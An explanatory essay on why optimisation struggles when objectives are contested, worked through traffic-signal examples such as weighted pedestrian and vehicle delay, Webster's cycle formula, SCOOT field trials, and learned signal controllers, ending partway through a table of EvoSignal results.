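# Why optimisation fails when the objective cannot be stated as a number: traffic control and other public decisions

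## What an optimiser must be told, and two things it may lack

Mathematical optimisation searches a set of options for the one that scores highest or lowest on a stated measure. Traffic engineers use it to time signals, airlines to roster crews, and programmers to train machine-learning systems. All of them need a rule that turns each option into a single number. A factory owner can often use cost or profit, but choosing the number is harder for public decisions. A new road saves some people time and exposes others to noise and danger, and those people may not agree on how much noise and danger the saved time is worth.

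An optimiser, the program or person that carries out the search, can go wrong because it lacks facts about the world, such as how many cars will arrive, or because it lacks a settled measure of what counts as better. The first problem is called unknown conditions and the second an unknown objective. More data and faster computers help a great deal with unknown conditions but may not help at all with an unknown objective. Planners have often mistaken an unknown objective for a shortage of data.

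### The parts of the problem

A small imaginary junction can illustrate the parts of an optimisation problem. One road meets one pedestrian crossing, and the signals repeat every 90 seconds. Vehicles have a green light for g seconds and pedestrians for p seconds. During the other 10 seconds the lights change and nobody may set off.

The decision variables are the quantities the engineer can choose, here g and p. A constraint is a condition that an option must meet, however well it scores. The first of the junction's three constraints is that the two green times must add up to 80 seconds. The second is that pedestrians must have at least 10 seconds, because a group at the kerb needs that long to set off. The third is that vehicles must have at least 30 seconds, because 600 arrive in an hour and a queue moves off at 1,800 an hour. The ratio of those two rates, 1/3, is the flow ratio, and if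 vehicles have green for less than a third of the cycle, the queue grows without end. The walking time can therefore be anything from 10 to 50 seconds.

The last thing an optimiser must be told is the objective function, the rule that gives each option a single number for the optimiser to maximise or minimise. The same parts appear in the early draughts and chess programs that the mathematician Norbert Wiener described in 1963 in *God and Golem, Inc*. The rules of the game restrict the machine to legal moves. The program combines considerations such as pieces lost and squares commanded into a "figure of merit" for each legal move, and the machine plays the move with the largest figure. Wiener conceded that the programmer might combine the considerations "in a somewhat arbitrary manner".

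The obvious thing to measure at the junction is waiting time. Suppose people and vehicles arrive at a steady rate. A pedestrian who arrives during the walking time does not wait. One who arrives during the other 90 − p seconds waits, on average, for half of that time. A fraction (90 − p)/90 of pedestrians arrive then, so the average wait over all pedestrians is (90 − p)/90 × (90 − p)/2, or (90 − p)²/180 seconds. A driver also waits for the queue in front to move off, which multiplies the average by 1/(1 − 1/3), or 1.5, and gives (90 − g)²/120 seconds.

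Three possible timings, Plans A, B and C, give pedestrians 10, 20 and 30 seconds of walking time, which leaves vehicles 70, 60 and 50 seconds of green. Under Plan A, vehicles wait an average of 3.3 seconds and pedestrians 35.6. The averages are 7.5 and 27.2 seconds under Plan B, and 13.3 and 20 seconds under Plan C.

### Adding up seconds that belong to different people

The engineer now has two aims, and the optimiser needs one number. The usual remedy is scalarisation, which means turning several aims into one number, usually by a weighted sum. A weight is the number that says how much one aim counts against another when they are added together. With 1.5 people in the average vehicle, 900 vehicle occupants and 400 pedestrians pass through the junction in an hour. If one second of a pedestrian's time counts for w seconds of a vehicle occupant's, the total to minimise is

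900 × (average vehicle wait) + w × 400 × (average pedestrian wait).

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking time (p) | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s |
| Vehicle green (g) | 70 s | 60 s | 50 s |
| Average vehicle wait | 3.3 s | 7.5 s | 13.3 s |
| Average pedestrian wait | 35.6 s | 27.2 s | 20.0 s |
| Hourly total, w = 1 | **17,222** | 17,639 | 20,000 |
| Hourly total, w = 1.5 | 24,333 | **23,083** | 24,000 |
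| Hourly total, w = 2 | 31,444 | 28,528 | **28,000** |

The totals are in weighted person-seconds, with the lowest in each row in bold, and the traffic is the same in all three rows. Plan A is best if a pedestrian's second counts the same as a vehicle occupant's, Plan B if it counts one and a half times as much, and Plan C if it counts double. The best plan changes from A to B at a weight of about 1.13 and from B to C at about 1.82.

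A weight of 1 is a judgement like any other, though it may look neutral because it counts a second of a pedestrian's wait the same as a second of a driver's. Someone might reasonably set it higher because they think standing in the rain beside a line of exhausts is worse than sitting in a dry car, or lower because they worry about delaying ambulances.

Some comparisons need no weight. Suppose an engineer gives vehicles 50 seconds and pedestrians 20, leaving 20 seconds idle where 10 would do. Vehicles then wait 13.3 seconds and pedestrians 27.2. Plan B dominates this timing because it cuts the vehicles' wait to 7.5 seconds and leaves the pedestrians' wait unchanged. The Pareto frontier consists of the options that nobody can improve on one aim without losing on another. Plans A, B and C all lie on it, as does every other permitted timing that uses the full 80 seconds.

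Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, thought that practitioners of operations research (the use of mathematical analysis to advise on military and business decisions) should look harder for dominance and worry less about finding the optimum. *Uncertainties in Operations Research* (Hitch, 1960) points out that it is much easier to find a system that dominates the one currently planned than to find one that dominates every alternative. This is good advice, and following it would rule out the careless timing, but dominance cannot rank A, B and C, the options people would argue over.

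A weighted sum can also rule out a plan that is on the frontier. If Plan B delayed vehicles by 9 seconds instead of 7.5, it would still be on the frontier of the three, because Plan A is worse for pedestrians and Plan C is worse for vehicles. But Plan B would not have the lowest total at any value of w. Plan A would have the lowest total up to a weight of about 1.45, and Plan C would above that. An engineer who relied on weights alone would never see a compromise that some people might well have preferred.

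Planners sometimes avoid the sum by keeping one aim as the objective and turning the rest into constraints. An online guide to urban transport planning from the University of Leeds recommends setting priorities among conflicting aims, and among the groups they affect, then treating the other aims as constraints. A city might improve safety for cyclists, for example, provided that the changes do not restrict buses too much. At the junction, this could mean minimising the vehicle wait while keeping the average pedestrian wait under 30 seconds. Plan B would then be the best of the three. Planners must still judge where to set the limit, and a limit of 25 seconds would have selected C.

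### What search methods do with the score

With only three plans, anyone can work out the totals and pick the lowest. Real problems have too many options for that, and the main types of search method use different rules for choosing which option to try next.

A gradient method follows the slope of the objective function. At Plan A, with a weight of 1, the total falls at a rate of about 56 person-seconds for each second of walking time added, so the program lengthens the walking time. The slope flattens as the walking time increases and reaches zero at about 13 seconds, where the program stops. With a weight of 2, the program continues to about 27 seconds.

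Evolutionary search needs no slope. The program scores a population of timings, discards the worst, makes altered copies and mixtures of the best, and repeats the process with the new population. This suits problems where the score changes erratically, or where the options are combinations of settings at hundreds of junctions.

In reinforcement learning the program does not need formulas for the waits either. It observes the queues, changes the lights or holds them, and receives a number, the reward, after each step. It moves by trial and error towards the behaviour that brings the largest total reward over time. Its objective function is called the reward function. At the junction the reward might be minus the weighted seconds people spent waiting since the last step. The program can learn how queues respond to the lights, but it cannot learn w this way, because w is already used to calculate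 the rewards it learns from.

All three methods compare options by a score that somebody else has supplied. Researchers have good reason to keep improving them. In the *French Roadmap for Complex Systems 2008-2009 Edition* (2009), a research agenda with more than 70 contributors, Jean-Pierre Müller and colleagues explain that current methods of optimal control need exponentially more computing power as the number of dimensions of the system grows, a limit known as the curse of dimensionality. But a faster search does not help institutions decide what to aim for. The same chapter says that those governing a complex system "first face the problem of defining desired objectives", often among stakeholders whose interests conflict.

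### A count and a weight

Now double the number of pedestrians. With 800 an hour, each counting the same as a vehicle occupant, the totals for Plans A, B and C are 31,444, 28,528 and 28,000. Those are the figures in the bottom row of the table, which came from 400 pedestrians who each counted double. The match is exact. The formula contains the number of pedestrians and their weight only as a product, and 800 × 1 is the same as 400 × 2. (This assumes a crossing wide enough that a crowd does not slow itself down.)

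The optimiser therefore treats the two cases alike and selects Plan C in both. For the engineer they are very different, because an hour of counting at the kerb would show whether 400 or 800 people cross, but no one can find out by observation whether a second of a pedestrian's time should count once or twice.

The difference also shows after a mistake. Suppose the engineer expects 400 pedestrians at a weight of 1, installs Plan A, and 800 turn up. Plan C would have saved 3,444 person-seconds every hour, a little under an hour of waiting, and a recount would reveal the error. Now suppose the count of 400 was right but the engineer should have used a weight of 2. The loss is again 3,444 person-seconds an hour, but only for someone who accepts the weight of 2. For someone who accepts a weight of 1, Plan A was correct and switching to Plan C would waste 2,778 person-seconds an hour. No measurement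 of the traffic can show which weight is right.

Hitch made much the same distinction in 1960, telling an audience of operations researchers that an analyst needs to know the probabilities of the possible events and the values of their outcomes to calculate an expected value. Hitch warned against neglecting uncertainty about the events. If an analysis rests on ten uncertain factors, and the best guess on each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, an analyst who uses only the ten best guesses ignores more than 99 per cent of what might happen. Analysts can sometimes reduce this uncertainty if they "buy information". For example, an air force that does not know which of two missile guidance techniques will work better can keep developing both until it learns more. Traffic signals that adjust to the vehicles they detect apply the same remedy every few seconds.

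Hitch saw "similar or worse difficulties" with the values and had no comparable remedy. In practice, analysts counted something physical, such as the expected number of targets destroyed, because that was much easier. Hitch believed nobody could defend this habit after thinking about it for five minutes. Counting expected targets gives the same score to a weapon system that is certain to destroy the enemy once and to one that destroys the enemy twice over half the time and is useless the other half.

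Seven years earlier, Hitch (1953) had complained more bluntly in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* that operations researchers had neglected the choice of objective function and had usually settled it by "assuming the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind". If they thought of several, they tried them all and compromised among the results, or let a commander do so.

In games, a machine can learn the weights from experience. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discusses draughts programs that searched the record of past games for the weighting of factors that best separated wins from losses. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them. This worked because the rules of draughts define winning and nobody disputed that goal, so which weights on pieces and mobility best served it was a question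 of fact. A traffic junction has no final score against which to test the weight given to pedestrians.

Wiener saw the danger of inventing an objective. Nobody could train a machine for nuclear war on real wars, so the programmers would have to use a war game. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might well win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. A milder example was a bottle factory that runs its machines for maximum output until the owner goes bankrupt with a warehouse of bottles nobody will buy.

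### Blaming the data

Public planners reached the same distinction from their own experience. From the 1960s onwards, John Friend, later with Allen Hickling, developed the strategic choice approach in public policy projects in several countries. It sorts the uncertainties that hold up a decision by the response they need. According to Hobbs (2023), uncertainty about evidence needs a relatively technical response, such as deeper investigation, while uncertainty about guiding values needs a political one.

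Friend also included uncertainty about related decisions, which calls for wider collaboration. For example, a neighbouring council might close its high street to cars. For the engineer at the junction this is an unknown condition, but no detector can resolve it because the council has not yet decided. Dealing with unknown conditions therefore sometimes means calling the people responsible or waiting for their decision, rather than taking a measurement.

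The best early evidence of what happens when the two problems are confused comes from transport planning, where governments spent heavily on large computer models of whole cities, regions and countries. One estimate put the US government's spending on transport modelling in the 1960s at around $800 million. In the 1970s, Studnicki-Gizbert of the Canadian Transport Commission argued in *Transport policy models and transport policy development* that models built to recommend policies depended on an adequate analysis of how the transport system worked, a usable set of objectives, and knowledge of which policy instruments would be effective. The major failures tended to come from the objectives and the instruments, but model builders talked mostly about the difficulty of analysing the system, which they usually blamed on the "data problem".

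This is one experienced practitioner's judgement, not based on a count of failed models, and weak policy instruments are also part of the problem. But it fits a 1965 forecast by the planner W. L. Garrison about the urban models of 1975. Garrison expected considerable progress in handling information but not in measuring goals. Ten years later, Studnicki-Gizbert found the forecast hard to fault.

Studnicki-Gizbert also borrowed the economist W. G. Waters's distinction between impact studies, which estimate what a measure will do, and evaluation studies, which are used to judge whether the result is worth having. An evaluation requires somebody to assign weights to the impacts. For the junction, the average waits in the table are impact estimates, and more data would improve them. The totals are an evaluation, and they depend on w.

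### Unstated, unmeasured and contested objectives

An objective can be unknown for different reasons, and some are much easier to deal with than others.

The objective may be merely unstated, because somebody knows what is wanted but has not passed it on. A council may have agreed years ago that pedestrians should count for more than drivers near schools, and left this out of the engineer's instructions. The engineer can ask the council or, failing that, may be able to infer the answer from its past decisions. If the council considered all three plans and chose B to minimise a weighted total, its weight must lie between about 1.13 and 1.82. Studnicki-Gizbert thought this kind of inference workable where an analyst serves the same decision-maker over a long period and takes part in successive decisions.

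An objective may also be unmeasured, meaning that people agree on what they want but have no figure that tracks it. Drivers and residents might both want a crossing that frail people are not afraid to use. No detector registers fear, so the engineer uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that the optimiser works on in place of what people want. Average waiting time is a rough proxy. The average pedestrian wait under Plan A is 35.6 seconds, but somebody who reaches the kerb just as the walking time ends waits 80 seconds, and the long waits may be the ones that tempt people to cross against the lights. Hitch's count of destroyed targets was also a proxy. Better instruments, or a survey of the people who use the crossing, can narrow the gap between the proxy and what people want.

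The hardest case is a contested objective, where the people affected want different things and there is no agreed measure to find. If the drivers insist on a weight of 1 and the residents on a weight of 2, the drivers will choose Plan A and the residents Plan C, even if both groups accept the same counts, formulas and table. Plan B is an attractive compromise because it comes second on both lists, but compromising in this way is itself a rule for settling disputes, and somebody would have to persuade both sides to adopt it.

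Inferring objectives from past choices is of little use here. Studnicki-Gizbert noted that it becomes much harder when several actors with conflicting goals share the decision, and harder still in city transport planning, where comprehensive plans are infrequent and outsiders do much of the work. The difficulty also arises outside cities, even within a single organisation with a chain of command. *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958), a RAND paper, describes the US Air Force's objectives in its decisions on the B-36 bomber as multiple, rapidly changing and partly in conflict.

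Facts and aims are not entirely separate, however. Studnicki-Gizbert expected objectives to be unstable, partly because people change their preferences as they learn more. If a survey showed that most of the pedestrians at the junction were schoolchildren, a driver who had insisted on a weight of 1 might accept 2. The survey would then have changed what the driver wanted, though another driver could read it and stay at 1.

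## Unknown conditions: signals that adapt to traffic nobody forecast

Suppose everyone agrees that the only aim of a set of traffic signals is to delay vehicles as little as possible. The engineer still has to find out how many vehicles will arrive, and when. Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1950s. They have made measurable progress, because they can test whether a new method shortens the delay.

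### The best cycle for a known flow

The simplest method is a fixed-time plan, a signal timetable that engineers work out from past traffic counts. A town usually has separate plans for the morning peak, the evening peak and the hours in between. Each plan sets the cycle, the time the signals take to run through all their stages once. According to teaching material from the University of Idaho, every change of lights wastes a few seconds, so short cycles waste more of the hour, but long cycles keep drivers waiting at red.

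In 1958 F. V. Webster, a British researcher, published a formula for the cycle that minimises average delay at an isolated junction:

C = (1.5L + 5)/(1 − Y)

L is the time lost in each cycle while the lights change, in seconds. Y is the total demand on the junction, found by adding up the flow ratio of the busiest approach in each stage. (As at the worked junction, a flow ratio is the rate of arrivals divided by the rate at which a queue moves off.)

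In a simple example, two one-way roads cross, each carrying 540 vehicles an hour, with queues that move off at 1,800 an hour. Each flow ratio is 0.3, so their sum, Y, is 0.6. If L is 10 seconds, the best cycle is 20/0.4, or 50 seconds. If traffic grows by a third, to 720 vehicles an hour on each road, Y rises to 0.8 and the best cycle doubles to 20/0.2, or 100 seconds.

Webster's formula for the average delay shows what a wrong cycle costs. Without a small correction term, it is

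d = C(1 − g/C)²/(2(1 − y)) + x²/(2q(1 − x)).

Here g is the green time on one road, y is its flow ratio and q is its arrivals per second. The degree of saturation, x, is the arriving traffic as a share of the most the green time can carry. The part before the plus sign is the wait if vehicles arrive at a steady rate. The rest is the extra wait from random arrivals, which grows without limit as x approaches 1.

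| Cycle | Average delay, 540 vehicles an hour per road | Average delay, 720 vehicles an hour per road |
|---|---|---|
| 50 s | **20.4 s** | no limit |
| 60 s | 20.8 s | 74.6 s |
| 70 s | 21.8 s | 51.7 s |
| 80 s | 23.1 s | 45.5 s |
| 100 s | 26.1 s | **43.0 s** |

An engineer with old counts of 540 vehicles an hour would install the 50-second cycle. It gives each road 20 seconds of green, which is enough for at most 720 vehicles an hour. When 720 arrive, there is no spare green time to clear a chance build-up, so the queues keep growing. Overestimating the traffic does much less harm, because a 100-second cycle in light traffic adds less than six seconds to each driver's delay.

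Zakariya and Rabia (2016), in *Estimating the minimum delay optimal cycle length*, point out that the formula overestimates the best cycle length when the junction is close to full. At Y = 0.95 it would give 400 seconds, while engineers usually cap the cycle at 90 to 120 seconds.

Signal plans go out of date. In *SCOOT*, Hunt, Robertson and colleagues (1981) estimated that a good set of plans took one to two weeks of work per junction, and many towns therefore used plans that were years old. When engineers in Leicester replaced six-year-old plans at 39 sets of signals, peak journey times fell by about 16 per cent. From this, Hunt and colleagues estimated that ageing plans add 4 or 5 per cent to delay each year, though other studies suggest about 3 per cent.

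### SCOOT's small changes

SCOOT (Split, Cycle and Offset Optimisation Technique) works without a stored plan. The Transport and Road Research Laboratory, then part of the British government, began work on it in 1973 and developed it with three signal companies. The system starts from whatever timings are in use and keeps changing them by a few seconds.

Wire loops in the road detect vehicles well before they reach the lights. A central computer allows for the time each vehicle needs to reach the stop line and estimates the queue there. It can then predict how the queue would change if the lights changed slightly earlier or later. Three routines use these predictions:

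- The split is the way the junction divides its green time between the approaches. A few seconds before each change of lights, the program compares changing early, on time or late. It picks the option that gives the lowest degree of saturation on the most heavily loaded approach. Part of each adjustment carries over to later cycles, so the timings follow lasting trends without chasing every chance bunch of cars.
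- The offset is the interval between a green light at one junction and a green light at the next. Once per cycle, the program tests whether moving a junction's timings a few seconds either way would reduce the Performance Index, which is mainly the sum of the average queues on the neighbouring streets.
- The cycle is common to a group of junctions. At intervals of at least two and a half minutes, the program lengthens or shortens it to keep the busiest junction at about 90 per cent saturation.

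In a network of 50 junctions, SCOOT makes some 6,000 decisions an hour about how to split green time, and about two-thirds of them leave the timings unchanged. Switching from one complete plan to another disrupts traffic for two or more cycles, so a new plan has to run for at least 10 or 15 minutes to make up for the disruption, and somebody has to forecast the traffic for that long. SCOOT needs no such forecast because it changes the timings in small steps. A faulty detector also does less harm, because later decisions can correct a bad one.

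### How much delay SCOOT saves

The laboratory tested SCOOT on the streets of Glasgow and Coventry. Cars with recording equipment drove sixteen set routes at the speed of the surrounding traffic, for about ten working days under SCOOT and ten under fixed-time plans. The researchers corrected the results for differences in traffic volume. It was a demanding comparison, because engineers had prepared the fixed-time plans to a high standard from recent traffic counts.

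SCOOT cut travel time by about 6 per cent at 40 junctions in central Glasgow, which Hunt and colleagues estimated was equivalent to 12 per cent less delay at the signals. The gains came in the off-peak hours and the evening, with no significant difference in the morning peak. The estimated saving in delay was 27 per cent at nine sets of signals along the Foleshill Road in Coventry, but the trial found no significant difference at 13 sets in Spon End, a Coventry suburb. The best overall estimate was a saving of 12 per cent.

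Two junctions had cancelled out the gains in the rest of Spon End. At one, SCOOT ran a special right-turn stage in every cycle, although drivers needed it only in the morning peak. SCOOT could shorten a stage but not drop it, because engineers had fixed the sequence in advance. After they changed the settings, the extra journey time through that junction fell from about 15 per cent to about 2 per cent.

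The laboratory was testing its own invention, but it reported the failures and measured real journeys. The evidence behind a better-known figure is weaker. In *Delivering the next generation of urban traffic management*, which announces a contract for a new control system, Transport for London (TfL) puts London's traffic delay 13 per cent lower than it would be without SCOOT. TfL does not explain there how it reached the figure, which probably comes from a simulation. ITS International's *TfL expands SCOOT adaptive traffic management* reports that TfL wanted to avoid the high cost of street trials, so the former government laboratory, now called TRL, modelled two parts of central London instead and found an average saving of 12.84 per cent across 600 junctions. ITS International describes the results as validated, but savings in normal traffic ranged from 8 to 29 per cent at one of the two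 sites, so the average is an unreliable guide to any particular junction. It is reassuringly close to the 12 per cent from Glasgow and Coventry, though the two figures may use different baselines.

### Lights that organise or teach themselves

Carlos Gershenson, a computer scientist, believes that traffic engineers have been treating an adaptation problem as an optimisation problem. *Self-Organizing Traffic Lights* (Gershenson, 2008) argues that a solution that is optimal for one traffic pattern may cause havoc when the pattern changes. *Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gershenson, 2019) adds that the number of waiting vehicles differs in every cycle, so the problem changes faster than anyone can optimise it.

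His alternative is a simple rule for each light. At every time step, the light counts the cars approaching its red signal and adds that number to a running total. When the total reaches a threshold (41 in the main experiment), the light turns green. One car alone must wait 41 steps, but four cars together need only 11. Lone cars therefore tend to wait until others join them, and a large enough group gets a green light before it reaches the junction. The gaps between groups let crossing traffic through. The lights coordinate this way without exchanging messages.

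Gershenson tested the rule in a simulated grid of ten streets by ten, where cars never turned. The rule gave the best results in light traffic. In heavy traffic the totals reached the threshold so quickly that the lights switched constantly and the streets jammed. Versions with a minimum green time, or with protection for groups already crossing, worked better, but at very high densities a crude scheme that changed all the lights in step did best. The other methods tested were fixed schemes and a simple method triggered by queues, so the experiment does not show how the rule would compare with SCOOT. Gershenson called the model "very abstract" and said that pilot studies would be needed before the rule was used on real streets.

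Gershenson's argument against calculating one best plan is persuasive, but the contrast between adapting and optimising is less sharp than it sounds, since SCOOT does both at once. His lights still depend on a threshold that somebody has to choose, and he judged them by average speeds, waiting times and the number of stopped cars.

Organic Traffic Control lets a signal controller learn its responses. It belongs to Organic Computing, a field that tries to give technical systems some of the adaptability of living things. Niederquell (2018), in *Self-Adaptive Systems in Organic Computing*, describes the field's general design as two layers on top of the system they control. A reactive layer responds quickly to changes and learns by trial and error which responses work best. A reflective layer revises the models behind those responses. At a junction, the reactive layer might learn which green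 times suit a wet Friday afternoon, and the reflective layer might help work out new ones when traffic is unlike any the system has handled before.

### Planning for a range of flows

An engineer who cannot adjust the signals continuously can still choose a plan that works tolerably in many conditions. Stochastic optimisation minimises the average result over the conditions that might occur. For the cycle at the two crossing roads, the problem is

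minimise over C: E[d(C, Y)],

where E stands for the average, weighted by the probability of each level of demand. Robust optimisation minimises the worst result instead:

minimise over C: the maximum of d(C, Y) over all Y in U,

where U is the set of demands the engineer wants to be ready for.

Suppose traffic is light on four days out of five and heavy on the fifth. Of the cycle lengths in the table, 80 seconds gives the lowest average delay, at 27.5 seconds. If only one day in ten is heavy, the cycle with the lowest average delay is 70 seconds. The robust choice is 100 seconds in both cases, because it is chosen to limit delay on heavy days, however often they occur. This makes the junction slower on every ordinary day.

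Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Optimization for Robust Traffic Signal Control in Uncertain Environments*, apply the stochastic approach to networks with thousands of junctions. One of their objectives is the expected delay

f₁(λ) = E[(1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ Dᵢ(t, λᵢ)],

where λᵢ is the share of the cycle that junction i spends on red, Dᵢ is its delay in period t, and T is the number of periods. The model treats weather, holidays and emergencies as random influences on traffic. Guo and colleagues also score each plan for steady flow across the network and for robustness. Their evolutionary search did better than several rival algorithms in simulations of Manhattan, Paris, São Paulo and Istanbul.

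Stochastic optimisation depends on accurate probabilities, and robust optimisation depends on which conditions the engineer includes in U. Better records can improve both the probabilities and the choice of U, but they cannot entirely settle whether to plan for the average day or the worst one, since that also depends on how much people mind an occasional terrible journey.

### From the simulator to the street

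Reinforcement learning could produce a controller that needs neither a stored plan nor a formula for delay. Researchers train these controllers in simulators, because trial and error on a real street would cause jams. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports 11 to 32 per cent less average delay in simulation, depending on the traffic movement, than with well-tuned signals that respond to detectors. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) used real hourly counts from a junction in Kuwait, but its simulated drivers never ran a red light, and several settings were the simulator's defaults rather than local measurements.

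It is uncertain how much of such a gain would carry over to real streets. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in one simulator and moved them to a second, which was deliberately altered to stand in for the real world. They compared 18 methods of reducing the loss in performance, using ten road networks based on places in the United States, Germany and China, and 33 kinds of mismatch between the simulators. Controllers transferred without any such method did worse under every kind of mismatch.

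The most damaging mismatch was a delay between the controller's decision and the change of lights. Real signals often run a countdown first, and the researchers tested delays of 20 to 60 seconds. Methods that predicted the traffic at the end of the countdown recovered most of the lost performance, while training with the delay alone recovered far less. For other mismatches, such as faulty sensors or different driving behaviour, no method helped in every case, and some made the controller perform worse than it did with no correction. These tests covered only vehicles, and the second test environment was also a simulator. None of the three 2026 studies used a learned controller to run real traffic.

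Letting the controller keep learning after installation could help, but it is risky. *Partially Detected Intelligent Traffic Signal Control* (Zhang, Leteurtre and colleagues, 2019) simulated a junction where the share of vehicles the controller could detect rose from 10 to 100 per cent over three years. Q-learning, a common learning method, sometimes made what the paper calls a "catastrophic update", a sudden change for the worse that could cause serious congestion on a real road. Three other methods adapted much more steadily.

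### Surges and changed routes

Each of these remedies works within a range. Hamilton, Waterson and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Evolution of Urban Traffic Control* that SCOOT, which adjusts signals in small steps, can fall behind when a stadium empties. They also cite a Toronto study that found 61 per cent less delay after a baseball game under SCOOT than under the old fixed-time plans, so a late response can still be far better than none. But changing the signal timings cannot add road space. If each of the two crossing roads carried 900 vehicles an hour, Y would be 1. The traffic would need green lights for the whole of every cycle, leaving no time to change them, and no method of control could stop the queues from growing.

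Drivers may also change their routes because the signals have improved. Suppose the two roads have light traffic and a new system shortens the signal cycle from 100 seconds to 50. The average delay falls from 26.1 to 20.4 seconds. If this attracts another 60 vehicles an hour to each road, the lowest average delay that any cycle can achieve rises to about 24.9 seconds, which removes most of the improvement. The city could still benefit if the new drivers left an even slower road, but a count at this junction would not show that. Hunt and colleagues treated less delay at the signals as equivalent to shorter journeys only while the distribution of traffic stayed much the same. Ten working days under each system could easily be too short to detect a gradual change in drivers' habits. The 2026 benchmark could not detect such a change because it used the same traffic demand in both simulators.

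Surges and changed routes are still unknown conditions, but researchers can study them with longer trials and wider counts because each remedy is judged by a measure that somebody fixed beforehand. SCOOT compares timings by queues and saturation, Guo and colleagues average a predefined delay, and a learning controller needs a reward. Al Rafi and colleagues tested controllers on an objective different from the one used in training, and one method improved the results by estimating the hidden weights. This was possible because the researchers had chosen those weights and scored the controllers by them. Engineers can also change the measure, but SCOOT would not do so by itself in response to any detector reading. Hunt and colleagues expected SCOOT to save fuel but slightly increase delay if its operators counted each stop as about 20 seconds of delay.

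## Unknown objectives at the same junction: whose delay counts

A detector can count the vehicles that stop at a red light, but it cannot measure how many seconds of delay a stop should count as. SCOOT's operators make a value judgement when they treat each stop as equivalent to 20 seconds of delay. Signal controllers contain many such judgements, some visible as weights and others hidden in the choice of units, detectors and default settings.

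### Delay plus stops

TRANSYT, a British program from the late 1960s that works out fixed-time plans for whole networks, sets out its judgements openly. It searches for the timings that minimise a performance index,

PI = Σᵢ (W wᵢ dᵢ + K kᵢ sᵢ),

where i stands for a link, a stretch of road leading to a stop line. The total delay on the link in an hour is dᵢ, and sᵢ is the number of stops. W is the cost of an hour of delay and K the cost of a stop. The extra weights wᵢ and kᵢ let the engineer make one link count for more than another, perhaps because it carries buses.

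The sum of queues in SCOOT's Performance Index is another way of measuring total delay. If an average of five vehicles are queuing throughout an hour, the total delay is five vehicle-hours.

The weight given to stops can decide which timing is better. Suppose one timing causes 6,000 vehicle-seconds of delay and 500 stops in an hour, and another causes 8,000 vehicle-seconds and 350 stops. If a stop counts as 10 seconds of delay, the totals are 11,000 and 11,500, and the first timing is better. If it counts as 20 seconds, they are 16,000 and 15,000, and the second is better. The totals are equal when a stop counts as about 13 seconds.

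Stops should be penalised because a vehicle that stops and pulls away burns more fuel and makes more noise and fumes. But the people who breathe the fumes are often not the people in the queue, so choosing K also means weighing residents' air against drivers' time. London has tried adjusting signals to reduce emissions. *Saving time for bus*, a presentation on the city's signals, reports that a trial on Putney High Street cut nitrogen oxide from buses by 43 per cent. That is a large effect, though it covers only buses, and an engineer could not work out from emissions readings how much extra delay it would have justified.

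In the conference address *Multi-criteria Assessment of Traffic Signal Control* (Boltze, 2019), the German traffic engineer Manfred Boltze said the first challenge was to include all relevant impacts, which he insisted engineers must measure. The second was to include all relevant road users.

### From vehicles to people

A sum of queues counts a full bus as one vehicle. Suppose a controller must hold one of two queues for ten seconds while it releases the other. The first has 12 cars with 1.5 people in each, and the second has two such cars and a bus carrying 40 people. Holding the first queue causes 120 vehicle-seconds of delay and holding the second causes 30, so a controller that counts vehicles releases the first. If it counts people instead, the delays are 180 and 430 person-seconds, and it releases the queue with the bus.

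Wu (2022), in *Exploring Person-based Signal Control Paradigms in Urban Road Networks*, studied signal control that measures delay per person rather than per vehicle. This requires knowing how many people are in each vehicle, which a wire loop in the road cannot detect but connected vehicles could report.

Counting people helps buses but may not help pedestrians. At the worked junction, an engineer who counts only vehicles will choose Plan A, because it gives pedestrians the shortest walking time the constraints allow. If each vehicle and each pedestrian counts as one unit, Plan B has the lowest total, at 15,389. But if each person counts as one, the 600 vehicles count as 900 people and Plan A has the lowest total. All three ways of counting sound reasonable, and an engineer could adopt any of them without noticing that it favours somebody.

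The detectors also affect whose delay counts. Stone's *Next-gen adaptive traffic management* explains that SCOOT was designed around the car, relies mainly on detectors in the road and cannot distinguish well between types of traveller. A push button at a crossing registers the same request whether one person is waiting or twenty. A formula that multiplies waiting time by the number of people detected gives no weight to anyone the detectors miss. Better sensors can correct this. Traffic Technology Today reports that Transport for London will have access to data from more than 1,000 cameras that can tell pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchair users, taxis and lorries apart.

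A default setting can matter as much as a weight. At most signal-controlled crossings, pedestrians have to request a green light. In 2021 TfL reversed this at 18 crossings, where the signal now stays green for pedestrians until a detector picks up an approaching vehicle. Pedestrians got an average of 56 extra minutes of green a day at each site, and TfL (2022) found quicker journeys on foot and "virtually no impact on traffic". If that result is right, much of the earlier red time for pedestrians had been of little use to drivers. The change could therefore be justified without weighting one group's delay against the other's, which is rarely possible at busier crossings.

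### How units and scales become weights

An experiment shows how much depends on the weights when the aims do conflict. In *EvoSignal* (2026), researchers at Monash University and four other institutions used a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write and revise programs for controlling traffic lights. The search began with 11 programs and made 200 attempts to improve them, testing each in a traffic simulator. The finished program runs without the language model.

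The main test used a network of 12 junctions in Jinan, China, with 6,295 vehicles in an hour. The researchers measured average travel time, the average number of vehicles queueing, and waiting time, which here means how long the vehicles stopped at any moment have been standing. All three are about vehicles. The score to maximise was

S = Σⱼ wⱼ/(1 + fⱼ/Cⱼ),

where fⱼ is one of the three measures, wⱼ is its weight, and Cⱼ is a scale that makes seconds and vehicles comparable. The scales were 100 seconds for travel time, 100 vehicles for queues and 50 seconds for waiting time.

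One search used weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for travel time, queues and waiting. A second used 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, so waiting hardly mattered. A third used the second set of weights on a network in Hangzhou, and the researchers then ran the resulting program unchanged in Jinan.

| Results on the main Jinan test | First program | Second program | Hangzhou program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 277.74 s | **271.85 s** | 274.51 s |
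| Vehicles queueing | 163.29 | **155.53** | 159.81 |
| Waiting time | **34.31 s** | 41.98 s | 40.32 s |
| Score with the first weights | **0.3978** | 0.3881 | 0.3884 |
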